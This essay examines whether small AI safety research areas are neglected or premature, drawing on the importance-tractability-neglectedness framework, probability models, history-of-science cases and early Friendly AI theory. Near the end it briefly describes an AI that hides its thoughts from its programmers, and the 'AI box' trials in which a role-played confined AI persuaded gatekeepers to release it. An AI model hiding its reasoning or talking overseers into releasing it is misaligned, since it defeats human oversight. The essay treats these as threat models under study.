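# Neglected or premature? How to read the small size of an AI safety research area

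## What do "neglected" and "premature" mean for a research area?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including systems more capable than any that exist today. Some of its areas had only a handful of researchers for years. An area can be this small because it is neglected, meaning that capable outsiders failed to notice questions they could have answered, or because it is premature, meaning that nobody, including its own researchers, has yet found a question that anyone could answer. More people would speed up the work in a neglected area but might achieve next to nothing in a premature one.

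### Crowdedness, neglectedness and tractability

Most of the vocabulary for comparing areas comes from cause prioritisation, the effective altruism movement's attempt to work out where an extra person or dollar does the most good. *Crowdedness* is how many people and how much money are already devoted to a problem. *Neglectedness* means only low crowdedness, and the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry lists "uncrowdedness" as another name. *Tractability* is the share of a problem solved by a given proportional increase in resources.

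The usual way to combine these goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, later the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

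The intermediate units cancel when the factors are multiplied. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines importance in plain English as how good it would be to solve the problem, and tractability as the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

The last factor favours small areas. Ten thousand dollars is a 10% increase for an area that spends $100,000 a year and a 0.01% increase for one that spends $100 million. If the two areas are equally important and equally tractable, the money does a thousand times as much good in the small one.

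The arithmetic rests on an assumption about diminishing returns. Write p(R) for the share of the problem solved with total resources R, and I for the value of solving all of it. An extra dollar then yields I × p′(R), which equals I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R). The bracket is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness, apart from a factor of 100 for the percentages. When every doubling of resources solves the same further share, p grows with the logarithm of R and the bracket stays constant, so the value of an extra dollar differs between equally important areas only because of their size. The scheme fits problems with constant or increasing returns badly, and Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version that replaces neglectedness with a more general factor, leverage.

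An area without answerable questions breaks the assumption in a different way. There p is flat, so a little more money solves nothing, and both the bracket and the product are close to zero however large 1/R is. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* treats the lack of any feasible plan as one of the few grounds for claiming that one problem is hundreds of times less tractable than another. Saulius Šimčikas made the milder point in 2020 that when almost no one is working in an area, the set-up costs of starting something very new can cancel out the advantage of being early. Small size may also be a sign of low tractability, in which case the factors are not independent.

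In everyday English, "neglected" implies that someone should have paid attention. A funder who reads that an area is neglected therefore tends to conclude both that few people work on it and that more people should, but the headcount supports only the first claim. The formula was meant to keep these claims separate by estimating tractability on its own. A funder who takes "neglected" to mean "wrongly ignored" assumes the area is tractable without checking.

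### What makes an area premature

A question is *workable* if present evidence, tools and concepts could answer it or allow measurable progress on it. An *overlooked area* stayed small although it contained workable questions. A *premature area* stayed small because it contained few or none at the time. Both are neglected in the technical sense.

A research question may lack an object to study, a tool or a concept. Around 2000, people working on Friendly AI theory asked how to give a superhuman AI goals that are good for humanity, but they had no such system to examine. When the object is missing, researchers can sometimes study an existing system that resembles it closely enough.

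Genetics provides an example of an idea that came before the tools needed to test it. The British physician Archibald Garrod argued in lectures published in 1909 that certain inherited disorders each came from a missing enzyme, which blocked a step in the body's chemistry. The geneticist Bentley Glass (1974) recounts in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* that the enzyme deficiencies were decisively demonstrated only much later. Human heredity was poorly suited to breeding experiments. George Beadle and his colleagues eventually generalised the result using the bread mould *Neurospora*, in which they could produce such errors almost at will. Beadle acknowledged in his Nobel lecture that they had added little in principle to what Garrod saw.

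Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces is an example of work that was premature because a concept was missing. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent discussed it in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). Between 1914 and 1916, Polanyi proposed that the force on a gas molecule depends only on its position, not on the other molecules around it, and he had strong experimental evidence. But physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in matter, and if the forces here were electrical, the molecules could not be independent in this way. No one could see how they might be until the 1930s, when quantum mechanics provided a different theory of cohesive forces.

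A premature question is easy to mistake for one that is impossible or merely hard. Some questions can never be solved, such as how to trisect every angle with ruler and compass. A premature question becomes workable when the missing input arrives, but until then it can look exactly like an impossible one. A hard question can be worked on now, though progress is slow. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubling the resources for a problem might cut its damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but might solve only a further 1% where it is slow. Effort at the 1% end achieves little by this measure, but it does achieve something. In practice, hard and premature areas are difficult to tell apart, because nobody can measure the difference between 1% and nothing in a field of five people.

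Other questions are unpopular, meaning that people could answer them but aren't interested in asking them. In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg call a discovery "postmature" if scientists could have made it earlier with methods they already had, understood it, and appreciated its implications. Their example is sex in bacteria, the exchange of genes between individuals. From the 1870s, bacteriologists followed Ferdinand Cohn in classing bacteria as organisms that reproduce only by splitting. They attributed reports of variation to contaminated cultures, and regarded experiments on it as error-prone and slightly disreputable. Geneticists worked on larger organisms. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the discovery was technically feasible from 1908. Lederberg and Edward Tatum made it in 1946, about two months after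 Lederberg arrived in Tatum's laboratory.

This is the closest the history of science comes to a worked example of an overlooked area, but it is not a clear-cut one. Lederberg was judging the lateness of his own discovery, and he and Zuckerman concede that postmaturity is always a retrospective conjecture. With the techniques of 1946, only about 5% of strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* show the effect, so a bacteriologist who had looked for it in 1908 would probably have found nothing, even though the effect exists. A question can therefore be workable and still be likely to yield nothing for the person who takes it up.

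### Stent's criterion and the case of DNA

Stent wanted a definition of prematurity that was not circular. Saying that scientists ignored a discovery because it was ahead of its time explains nothing if "ahead of its time" only means that scientists ignored it. He therefore proposed that a discovery is premature if nobody can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by "a series of simple logical steps".

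His main example was the work of Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, who reported in 1944 that an extract of DNA from a virulent strain of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, could turn a harmless strain virulent. This implied that genes consist of DNA. But chemists believed that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order in every organism, and a molecule that never varies cannot carry hereditary information. The common view was that genes were made of proteins, which vary enormously. *A Speculative History of DNA* records that the crystallographer Dorothy Wrinch suggested this in 1936.

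According to Stent, geneticists knew of Avery's result and did not distrust it, but they could not do much with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, H. J. Muller, the leading theorist of the gene, contributed an essay on the gene's nature that mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ from species to species, so the molecule might vary after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium injects mainly its DNA and leaves most of its protein outside. Biologists could connect this result with what they now accepted, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

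Stent went further and defended the people who ignore premature work. Around 1960 some psychologists claimed that an untrained animal could acquire a trained animal's memory through an injection of its tissue. Most neurophysiologists didn't bother to check, and Stent thought they were right, since no chain of reasonable inference linked the claim to anything known about the brain, and researchers could not have built on even a true result. Polanyi, who had suffered from this attitude himself, agreed that a scientific community must presume that evidence against its shared view is invalid, and must accept that it will sometimes reject good work. Stent also suspected that the memory results were false, so his criterion for prematurity does not separate ideas that will be vindicated from ideas that deserve their obscurity.

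Avery's work now looks like a weak example of prematurity. Glass heard Avery's group report further results at the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor symposium, and he remembered great interest and wide discussion. By 1951 other researchers had transformed a different trait, resistance to penicillin, and had found the effect in other kinds of bacteria. Hershey and Chase attended these meetings. Glass thought eight years from claim to proof was quick for a small field recovering from a war, and that geneticists held back mainly because they doubted that a result in one trait of one bacterium applied to genes in general. He accepted Stent's criterion for Garrod's work, Mendel's laws of inheritance and Miescher's discovery of nucleic acid, which took roughly 36, 35 and 75 years to be recognized, but he wanted lack of generality added as a separate cause of neglect. Lederberg also objected, in a reply to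 Stent on the "alleged prematurity" of Avery's work that *Scientific American* did not publish.

The strongest evidence against Stent's reading comes from the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*. Chargaff had been working on lipoproteins, but he switched his laboratory to nucleic acids after reading the 1944 paper. Although most geneticists may have been unable to build on Avery's discovery, a biochemist could, and the research that removed the obstacle to the discovery began as a response to it.

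Accepted knowledge differs from one discipline to the next, so the epidemiologist Ernest Hook, in *Scientific Dissent* (2021), restates the criterion relative to "a field". By his account, microbiologists soon repeated Avery's experiments, protein chemists suspected contamination, and most geneticists, who studied higher organisms and had no training in biochemistry, could not judge between them. Hook had earlier brought scientists, historians and philosophers together to examine Stent's thesis in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002). Stephen Brush, who praised the book, remarked that they reached no agreement on the concept. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* lists Polanyi's theory, one of Stent's own examples, under "Disputable Cases", together with Garrod's work. Elihu Gerson's chapter, "Premature Discovery Is Failure of Intersection among Social Worlds", objects that the gap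 lies between groups of people, not between a claim and the state of knowledge, as Stent thought. If Gerson is right, some apparently premature work is really overlooked work, and the remedy is to introduce the right people to each other.

Stent thought people could recognise prematurity in the present, and gave memory transfer as an example, but Zuckerman and Lederberg thought people could recognise it only in hindsight. Zuckerman and Lederberg also use the word more loosely, for discoveries that went unnoticed because the discoverer was obscure or the discovery conflicted with the doctrine of the day. Stent's narrower sense is more useful here because the looser one does not separate neglect from prematurity as explanations for an area's small size.

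### From discoveries to areas

Stent's criterion starts from an existing result. A premature area usually has few results or none, so the chain of steps must instead start from what researchers know and can do now and lead to work that would answer at least part of the question. The test is whether anyone can describe the next experiment, measurement or proof, and say what outcome would count as progress. Historians call Mendel's discovery premature partly because he turned out to be right, but an area can be premature even if every conjecture its founders made was wrong.

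Some questions in a research area can be premature while others are ready to be worked on. In 1944, nobody could have worked out how DNA specifies a trait, but a biochemist could measure whether its four units occur in the same proportions in every species, and Chargaff had the answer by 1950. Both questions belonged to the chemistry of heredity. Calling a whole area premature therefore means that few or none of its questions are workable, and that judgment can change depending on which questions one includes in the area.

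*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on back-of-the-envelope calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, recommends defining a problem so that it covers only what people now alive can predictably affect. It also warns against combining the importance of a broad version of a problem with the spending on a narrow one. For example, combining the importance of making superhuman AI safe with the headcount of one five-person area within that task gives a high score, whether or not those five people have anything they can work on.

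## How much does an area's small size say about whether it can be worked on?

If only five people work in an area, two funders can draw opposite conclusions. One may see a reason to enter because the easy results must still be there, while the other may see a warning because capable people have presumably already looked at the area and found nothing to do.

### Cheap gains or a warning sign

The case for entering rests on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt set out the reasoning in a series of essays on research priorities that he began in 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of Oxford University. It needs four premises:

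1. The area contains many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude.
2. The easy problems are worth about as much as the hard ones.
3. Researchers solve the easier problems first.
4. Few people have worked in the area, so most of the easy problems remain.

If all of this holds, the next researcher will achieve more here than in a crowded area, and the gains will shrink at a predictable rate. If about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of effort as take 100 to 1,000, solving the harder group takes about ten times the effort and brings the same benefit. Each doubling of total effort then brings the same benefit, a pattern called logarithmic returns. This pattern roughly holds even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled an area of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers divide their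 effort equally among all the unsolved ones. They have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort and 58 after 1,000. Between those two points, the benefit of an extra unit of effort falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns.

He warned that the pattern can break down near the beginning of a field, which is where a five-person area is. The pattern holds only if some problems are easy enough to make progress on with existing tools. A premature area has few or no such problems, however little work anyone has done there.

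The case against entering the area is that it has stayed small, so it probably contains no workable question. Capable researchers look for problems they can solve, since they gain from solving them, and a fair number of them have considered this area. If it contained a workable question, at least one of them would probably have noticed it, made progress and drawn in others. This argument assumes that someone who noticed a workable question could have acted on it.

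The two arguments are compatible, because diminishing returns concern how much a newcomer would gain if the area is workable, while selection concerns how likely it is to be workable. The two are easy to confuse. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for example, asks whether a grant would support an approach neglected by other funders, and lists neglectedness among the factors that make a grant more likely to succeed. Neglect can raise the value of a success, but it raises the odds of success only if other funders stayed away for reasons unrelated to the work's prospects.

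### What small size does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight the selection argument deserves. The figures here are illustrative.

Start at even odds that an area is workable. Suppose that a workable area would stay small with probability 0.3, because someone usually finds the questions, and a premature one with probability 0.9. Then

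P(workable | small) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

Now suppose that stigma or a lack of funding keeps people out, so even a workable area would stay small with probability 0.8. The chance that the area is workable becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45), or 47%. Small size therefore lowers the chance only slightly, whereas with free entry it halved it.

The probability that a workable area stays small depends on how many people considered it and how free each was to work on it. If 24 capable people consider the area, and each independently has a 5% chance of starting work that takes off, the chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 24, or 0.29. If stigma cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that none does rises to 0.79. Both figures probably understate the chance, because people with the same training and the same career worries may make much the same decision rather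 than deciding independently.

An area's small size is evidence that it is premature only to the extent that people were free to enter it. If nobody was free to enter, workable and premature areas stay small equally often, so small size doesn't change the odds that an area is workable. Small size is almost never evidence that an area *is* workable, because that would require premature areas to grow more often than workable ones. This might happen when a subject is fashionable and people rush into it with nothing to work on.

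Funders can misjudge whether people are available to work on an area, because their own behaviour affects it. Karnofsky (2014), in *The importance of committing to causes*, reported that the interest his team showed in a cause, including its perceived willingness to pay, strongly affected the giving opportunities it could find. A funder who has never shown interest in an area therefore learns very little about it from receiving no proposals.

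### Problems of unknown difficulty

A funder weighing the size of the gain against the risk of prematurity needs both in one calculation. Cotton-Barratt supplied most of what that calculation requires in an essay about problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate. He assumed that spending some threshold amount of resources, D, solves a problem completely and that spending less achieves nothing. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to what Friendly AI theorists hoped to do. People can't name even the order of magnitude of D for problems like these. As a rough criterion, he suggested that they would give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing D.

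A simple way to represent this ignorance is a log-uniform prior over the problem's difficulty, which gives every tenfold range between a lower limit a and an upper limit b the same probability. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then ln(z/a) / ln(b/a). If z units have brought no success, difficulties below z are ruled out, and the chance that the next unit solves the problem is 1 / (z ln(b/z)).

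Cotton-Barratt accepted that this prior is never exactly right. He also considered a Pareto distribution, which makes the chance from the next unit proportional to 1/z. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed that distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a commenter asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution, and how the model improved on just judging whether Friendly AI or fusion seemed easier. One answer is that the model takes account of past effort, so if two problems look equally hard, the one that has received less effort is the better bet.

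On either prior, though, enough money is certain to solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt noted that some problems will turn out to be impossible, and for a funder today a premature problem is no better. So let q be the chance that the problem is premature, in which case no amount of spending would solve it now. The chance of still having no solution after z units is q + (1 − q) ln(b/z) / ln(b/a). The probability density for solving the problem at exactly z is (1 − q) / (z ln(b/a)). Dividing the density by the chance of having no solution so far gives

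chance of success per extra unit = (1 − q) / (z × [q ln(b/a) + (1 − q) ln(b/z)])

With q = 0 this is Cotton-Barratt's own formula. Take a = 1 and b = 10,000, and compare a small area, where people have spent 10 units, with a large one, where they have spent 1,000:

| Chance that the problem is premature (q) | Success per extra unit after 10 units | Success per extra unit after 1,000 units | Advantage of the small area |
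|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45% | 0.043% | 33 times |
| 0.5 | 0.62% | 0.0087% | 71 times |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.0012% | 95 times |

When both problems are certainly workable, the small area has an advantage of 33 times, not 100, because researchers in the large area have already ruled out three-quarters of the range of difficulties. If their problem is solvable, they are getting close. Raising q for both areas lowers every figure but increases the small area's advantage. A funder can therefore dismiss a small area as premature only if it is more likely to be premature than the alternative, not merely because research in general often is.

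A small area loses its advantage over a large one only if it is much more likely to be unworkable. If the large area is certainly workable, the small area's probability of being unworkable, q, has to reach 0.96. If people have spent 100 units in the large area instead of 1,000, q has to reach only 0.81.

The Bayes example does not reach that point. With free entry, the area has a 25% chance of being workable, so q is 0.75, and a unit spent there is still about seven times as likely to succeed as one spent in the large area. With stigma, q is 0.53 and the unit is about thirteen times as likely to succeed. But the example assumes that only two dozen people considered the area. If each person has a 5% chance of starting something that takes off, q passes 0.96 once 65 people have looked and none has succeeded. If each has a 1% chance, it takes about 330 people. So before a funder is put off by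 an empty area, it would help to find out how many capable people have seriously considered it.

q and z are not independent, though the formula treats them as separate inputs. Failed effort is evidence that a problem is premature. Starting from q = 0.5, the chance that it is premature rises to 57% after 10 units of effort without success and to 80% after 1,000, so a low z is a good sign. But people also withhold effort from problems they think are premature, and to the extent that they judge well, a low z is a bad sign. Varying z in the formula while holding q fixed ignores this selection argument.

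In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt nearly accounted for prematurity. He split tractability into the likelihood of eventual success, a term for how long success might take, and an adjustment for whether success is plausible at the current stage. The time term contains a logarithm, so bad guesses about difficulty have little effect on the estimate. For fusion, he assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time people had spent 100 times the resources spent so far. Each extra dollar would then yield about $22 of expected benefit. That figure would only halve if the same chance required 10,000 times the resources, but would fall to about $2 if the chance were 5%.

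He concluded that tractability may matter less than a problem's scale and neglectedness. This holds for problems that might turn out to be easy. He said the tractability of other problems can be "killed" by considerations such as those that apply to a perpetual motion machine, which is likely impossible, or to sending people to other stars, which nobody could do soon. An early and very small research area may also be one where nobody could succeed soon, and its size doesn't help us tell whether it is.

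### Why people leave workable questions alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when an individual can expect to spot and exploit a failing that everyone else has left alone. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and one of the first people to work on Friendly AI, groups the causes of such failings into three kinds. Sometimes the people who make a decision would gain nothing from making it well. Sometimes they can't get reliable information that others have. And sometimes everyone would be better off under a different arrangement, but nobody can profitably switch to it alone.

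Academic researchers, for example, may be unable to switch subjects alone. Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, and researchers write what those journals accept. Young scientists in a subject without a journal or a department have nowhere to publish and nobody to hire them, so few people enter it and it stays too small to support either. This can happen even if nobody believes the subject is empty. Papers far from an author's earlier work also tend to have less impact, which further discourages researchers from leaving an established field. A wasted year does less harm to a tenured professor than to a doctoral student.

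Stigma keeps researchers away by threatening their reputations, as it did with the bacteriologists who avoided experiments on variation. It weakens the selection argument most when it is strongest among the people best qualified to judge the area, because their absence is then no evidence of whether the area can be worked on.

Yudkowsky's main example combines several of these causes. American hospitals gave infants who could not digest food an intravenous formula whose fat came from soybean oil. By his account, 37% of a group of infants with liver damage who stayed on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of a group given fish oil. As late as 2012, only one hospital in the country could supply a correct formula. Researchers had run a few dozen small studies but no large one. The question was plainly workable, but scientists would have earned little credit for confirming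 what the small studies had suggested. The beneficiaries were also infants, who, like animals and people not yet born, can't pay for research or lobby for it.

A problem can also stay unexplored because it is hard to explain. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that because leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand is unsolved, solving the legible problems mainly brings the release forward, with the illegible ones still open. He expects problems that leaders can't understand to be illegible to researchers and funders as well, "and hence neglected". His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists the competence of AI systems at philosophy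 as a problem that is still largely illegible.

Dai compares legible and illegible problems of equal tractability, which leaves open whether anyone could make progress on the illegible ones. One commenter asked for examples of problems that had once seemed like navel-gazing and were now obviously important, and suspected that many entries on any list of neglected problems "will have been neglected for good reason". Dai replied by listing the problems he had tried to explain over the years, and said some had become more legible. This is evidence that people understand those problems better, but much weaker evidence that anyone can solve them.

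An illegible problem looks much like a premature one to outsiders, because in both cases its proponents can't explain to them what they would do next. Once somebody states the problem clearly, other people can see where to start if it was only illegible. If it was premature, they may all agree that it matters and still have nothing to do. Open Philanthropy considered philanthropists well placed to fund work that is hard to justify to a wide audience and whose importance takes deep knowledge to recognise. A proposal with no substance can fit the same description, so funders have to rely on their own knowledge to tell the difference.

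Dai also paraphrases a counterargument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A less legible problem, such as aligning AI systems far more capable than today's, may have more legible prerequisites, such as aligning current models. If Christiano is right, an area can be small because people who care about its questions are sensibly working on the prerequisites first.

These explanations are too easy to find. Career incentives, journals and funders are imperfect everywhere, so supporters of any empty area can give a reason why clever people stayed away. Such a reason matters only if the barrier kept out people who would otherwise have found something, and the best way to check is to look for a place that didn't have the barrier.

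### Failed attempts and set-up costs

A headcount also misses the people who tried and left. A researcher who spends six months on a question and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing, so the next person to consider the area sees one that looks untouched. Suppose an area appears to have received 10 units of effort, but researchers have spent another 90 on attempts they abandoned. With q = 0.5, the next unit appears to have a 0.62% chance of success when the real chance is 0.07%, so the area looks between eight and nine times as promising as it is. This distortion is worst in the areas that look most neglected, since 90 hidden units would make little difference to an area with 1,000 visible ones.

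However, hidden failures don't prove that an area is premature. An attempt can fail in a workable area because of bad luck or the wrong material, as an early search for mating in bacteria probably would have. If ten people fail in the same way with the same method, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The details of the attempts are more informative than their number, and in a small area a few conversations may be enough to learn them.

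Set-up costs also reduce the value of the first money spent in an area. New areas often need software, data, training or a shared vocabulary before anyone can attempt the first result. Cotton-Barratt notes that his approximation fails for a task of unknown difficulty that includes a predictable part costing 1,000 units, because no total below 1,000 can be enough. Suppose that a problem's difficulty is anywhere between 1 and 10,000 units, and that it also requires 100 units of preparation. A funder who spends 50 units has no chance of success, and will be tempted to conclude that the area is unworkable. One who spends 200 units has a 50% chance if the problem is workable. Without the preparation, 100 units would have given the same chance. A pilot too small to cover the preparation can therefore show little about whether the problem is workable.

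Set-up costs also weaken the selection argument. If nobody can make progress alone, individuals may each look at a workable area, correctly judge that they would fail, and stay out. Their absence would not show that a well-funded group would fail too.

### Consciousness science before 1990

Consciousness was a marginal subject in scientific psychology for much of the twentieth century, and is now a thriving one. It offers a test of these explanations because the delay could be due to taboo or to the lack of a good way to watch a healthy human brain at work. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, arrived in the early 1990s, at about the time that interest in consciousness took off, but this timing fits both explanations.

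*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) traces the taboo to 1913, when the psychologist John Watson proposed that a scientific psychology should deal only with observable stimuli and responses. He was reacting to colleagues who freely used consciousness to explain almost any behaviour, in animals as well as people. His followers, the behaviourists, essentially banned subjective experience from experimental psychology for much of the first half of the century. They kept the vocabulary, though. LeDoux (2014) points out that they still studied fear, but concentrated on observable events. The cognitive psychologists who displaced them preferred to study information processing and also seldom studied consciousness.

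Doctors and physiologists never observed the ban, so their work suggests what psychologists might have found without it. In the 1930s and 1940s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied electrical currents to the brains of awake epileptic patients to find the regions he had to spare when he operated. The patients told him what they experienced, whereas physiologists who had earlier stimulated similar regions in monkeys could only guess what the animals experienced. Penfield's results were compelling evidence that the cerebral cortex has a role in conscious experience, and he obtained them without a scanner, in the middle of the behaviourist period.

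Later work on patients went further. From the 1950s the psychologist Brenda Milner studied a man known as H.M., who could not form new conscious memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes. He could still learn to draw an object while watching his hand in a mirror. In the 1960s and 1970s Michael Gazzaniga tested people whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. He presented the words "stand up" to the right half of one patient's brain. The patient stood up. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not received the words, and he explained that he needed to stretch.

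Blindsight is the case that most clearly favours the taboo explanation. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there far more often than chance. Researchers had already reported that some patients kept residual vision, and in 1967 Larry Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey described a monkey that responded to visual stimuli without a visual cortex. It was unclear what the patients or the monkey experienced. Weiskrantz then gave patients "commentary keys", which they pressed after each guess to indicate whether they had consciously seen the stimulus or were responding on some other basis. The equipment was trivial, and LeDoux and colleagues attribute the step to Weiskrantz's open attitude towards subjective experience, which ran against the norms of experimental vision research at the time.

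The role of Francis Crick and Christof Koch supports the same conclusion. Many accounts date the modern science of consciousness from their 1990 paper, which recommended starting with visual awareness because so much was known about the visual system. According to LeDoux and colleagues, most earlier researchers had focused on vision for the same reason. If so, the paper mainly contributed enthusiasm and respectability. Crick had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, so he risked less by taking up a subject that might have harmed a younger scientist's career.

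Even without a taboo, psychologists would not have had a full science of consciousness in 1920. The decisive patients existed only because surgeons had begun performing certain operations. Milner's 1954 doctoral thesis opened with a long review of what lesions in monkeys had revealed about the temporal lobe, much of it learned recently. Patients were also rare, and researchers could not choose where the damage fell. Weiskrantz suspected that visual signals have to reach the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before a person becomes aware of them. Brain imaging later supported him. A patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field showed more prefrontal activity when seeing consciously than when merely guessing right. Without imaging, nobody could have made that comparison nearly so directly within one human brain.

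Taboo and missing tools therefore held back different questions. Psychologists could have studied whether people can respond to things they are not aware of decades before most of them did. The question of which activity in a particular person's brain accompanies awareness was largely premature until scanners became available. The evidence that the first question was workable that early comes mostly from people with a stake in it, since LeDoux worked on split-brain patients as Gazzaniga's student and is partly describing the importance of his own early research. But the dates of the experiments and the simplicity of the commentary keys don't depend on his judgement.

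The history also shows that a headcount can be badly wrong. Scientists held conferences on consciousness and the brain in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and Karl Lashley, Donald Hebb and Roger Sperry, three of the best-known brain researchers of the century, all published theories of it. But most of the useful experiments came from people who would have said they studied memory, epilepsy or vision. A count of consciousness researchers in 1975 would have missed many of them.

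## What did early Friendly AI theory ask and produce before there were systems to study?

Friendly AI theorists had no superhuman AI to study, whereas psychologists who wanted to study consciousness always had conscious people. The theorists instead reasoned about what such an AI would be like, and from 2013 they mainly proved theorems about idealised versions of it.

### A design for an AI that nobody could build

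Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says they wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning it with human values would be a problem. Yudkowsky himself recalls changing his mind at twenty, in 1999 or 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's early tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build this AI themselves, and in 2001 they started a programming language for it called Flare, which they cancelled in 2003.

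Yudkowsky interrupted a paper on how to design a superhuman AI so he could write a short companion piece about making it friendly. That piece became the main product of these years. When he circulated the first version in April 2001, he reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that it was more than twice as long as the rest of the design.

By "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, meant an AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He divided the task into three problems:

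- *content*: getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly
- *acquisition*: building an AI that can learn what is friendly
- *structure*: building an AI that wants to learn it

He considered only structure unique to Friendly AI, because any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would have to be good at learning anyway. Programmers who wrote a list of rules would almost certainly get some of them wrong. With the right structure, the AI would want to find and correct their mistakes.

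Yudkowsky designed for the worst case, as engineers do. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue cautiously assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky therefore assumed an AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, can hide its thoughts from its programmers, and can rewrite any part of its own goal system. He treated neural networks that can't inspect or rewrite themselves as an easier case that a careful designer shouldn't count on.

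He pictured the AI's goals as explicit quantities. In his simplest example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, so the AI does A. He warned that such a diagram resembled the AI's thoughts only as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind.

Yudkowsky thought that anyone claiming Friendly AI was feasible first had to show that a given goal architecture could recover from its programmers' errors. At this stage, a convincing argument would have counted as an answer. He could only argue about the architecture, because nobody could build the AI that was supposed to use it.

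The nearest thing to an experiment was a pair of "AI box" trials in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. Both gatekeepers let him out. The participants kept the conversations private, so other people didn't learn what had persuaded the gatekeepers.

### Extrapolating human values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned to what goal an AI should have. Even if an AI faithfully pursued whatever goal its designers gave it, a simple goal would go wrong. For example, an AI that learns to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

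Yudkowsky's basic example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Other cases require more than supplying a missing fact. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

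The proposal extends this to everyone. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs and predicts what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It tracks how unpredictable the result is (*spread*), how self-contradictory it is (*muddle*) and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today (*distance*). It then looks for agreement, taking into account how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

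In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if humanity's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If its predictions were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky also suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could reject it.

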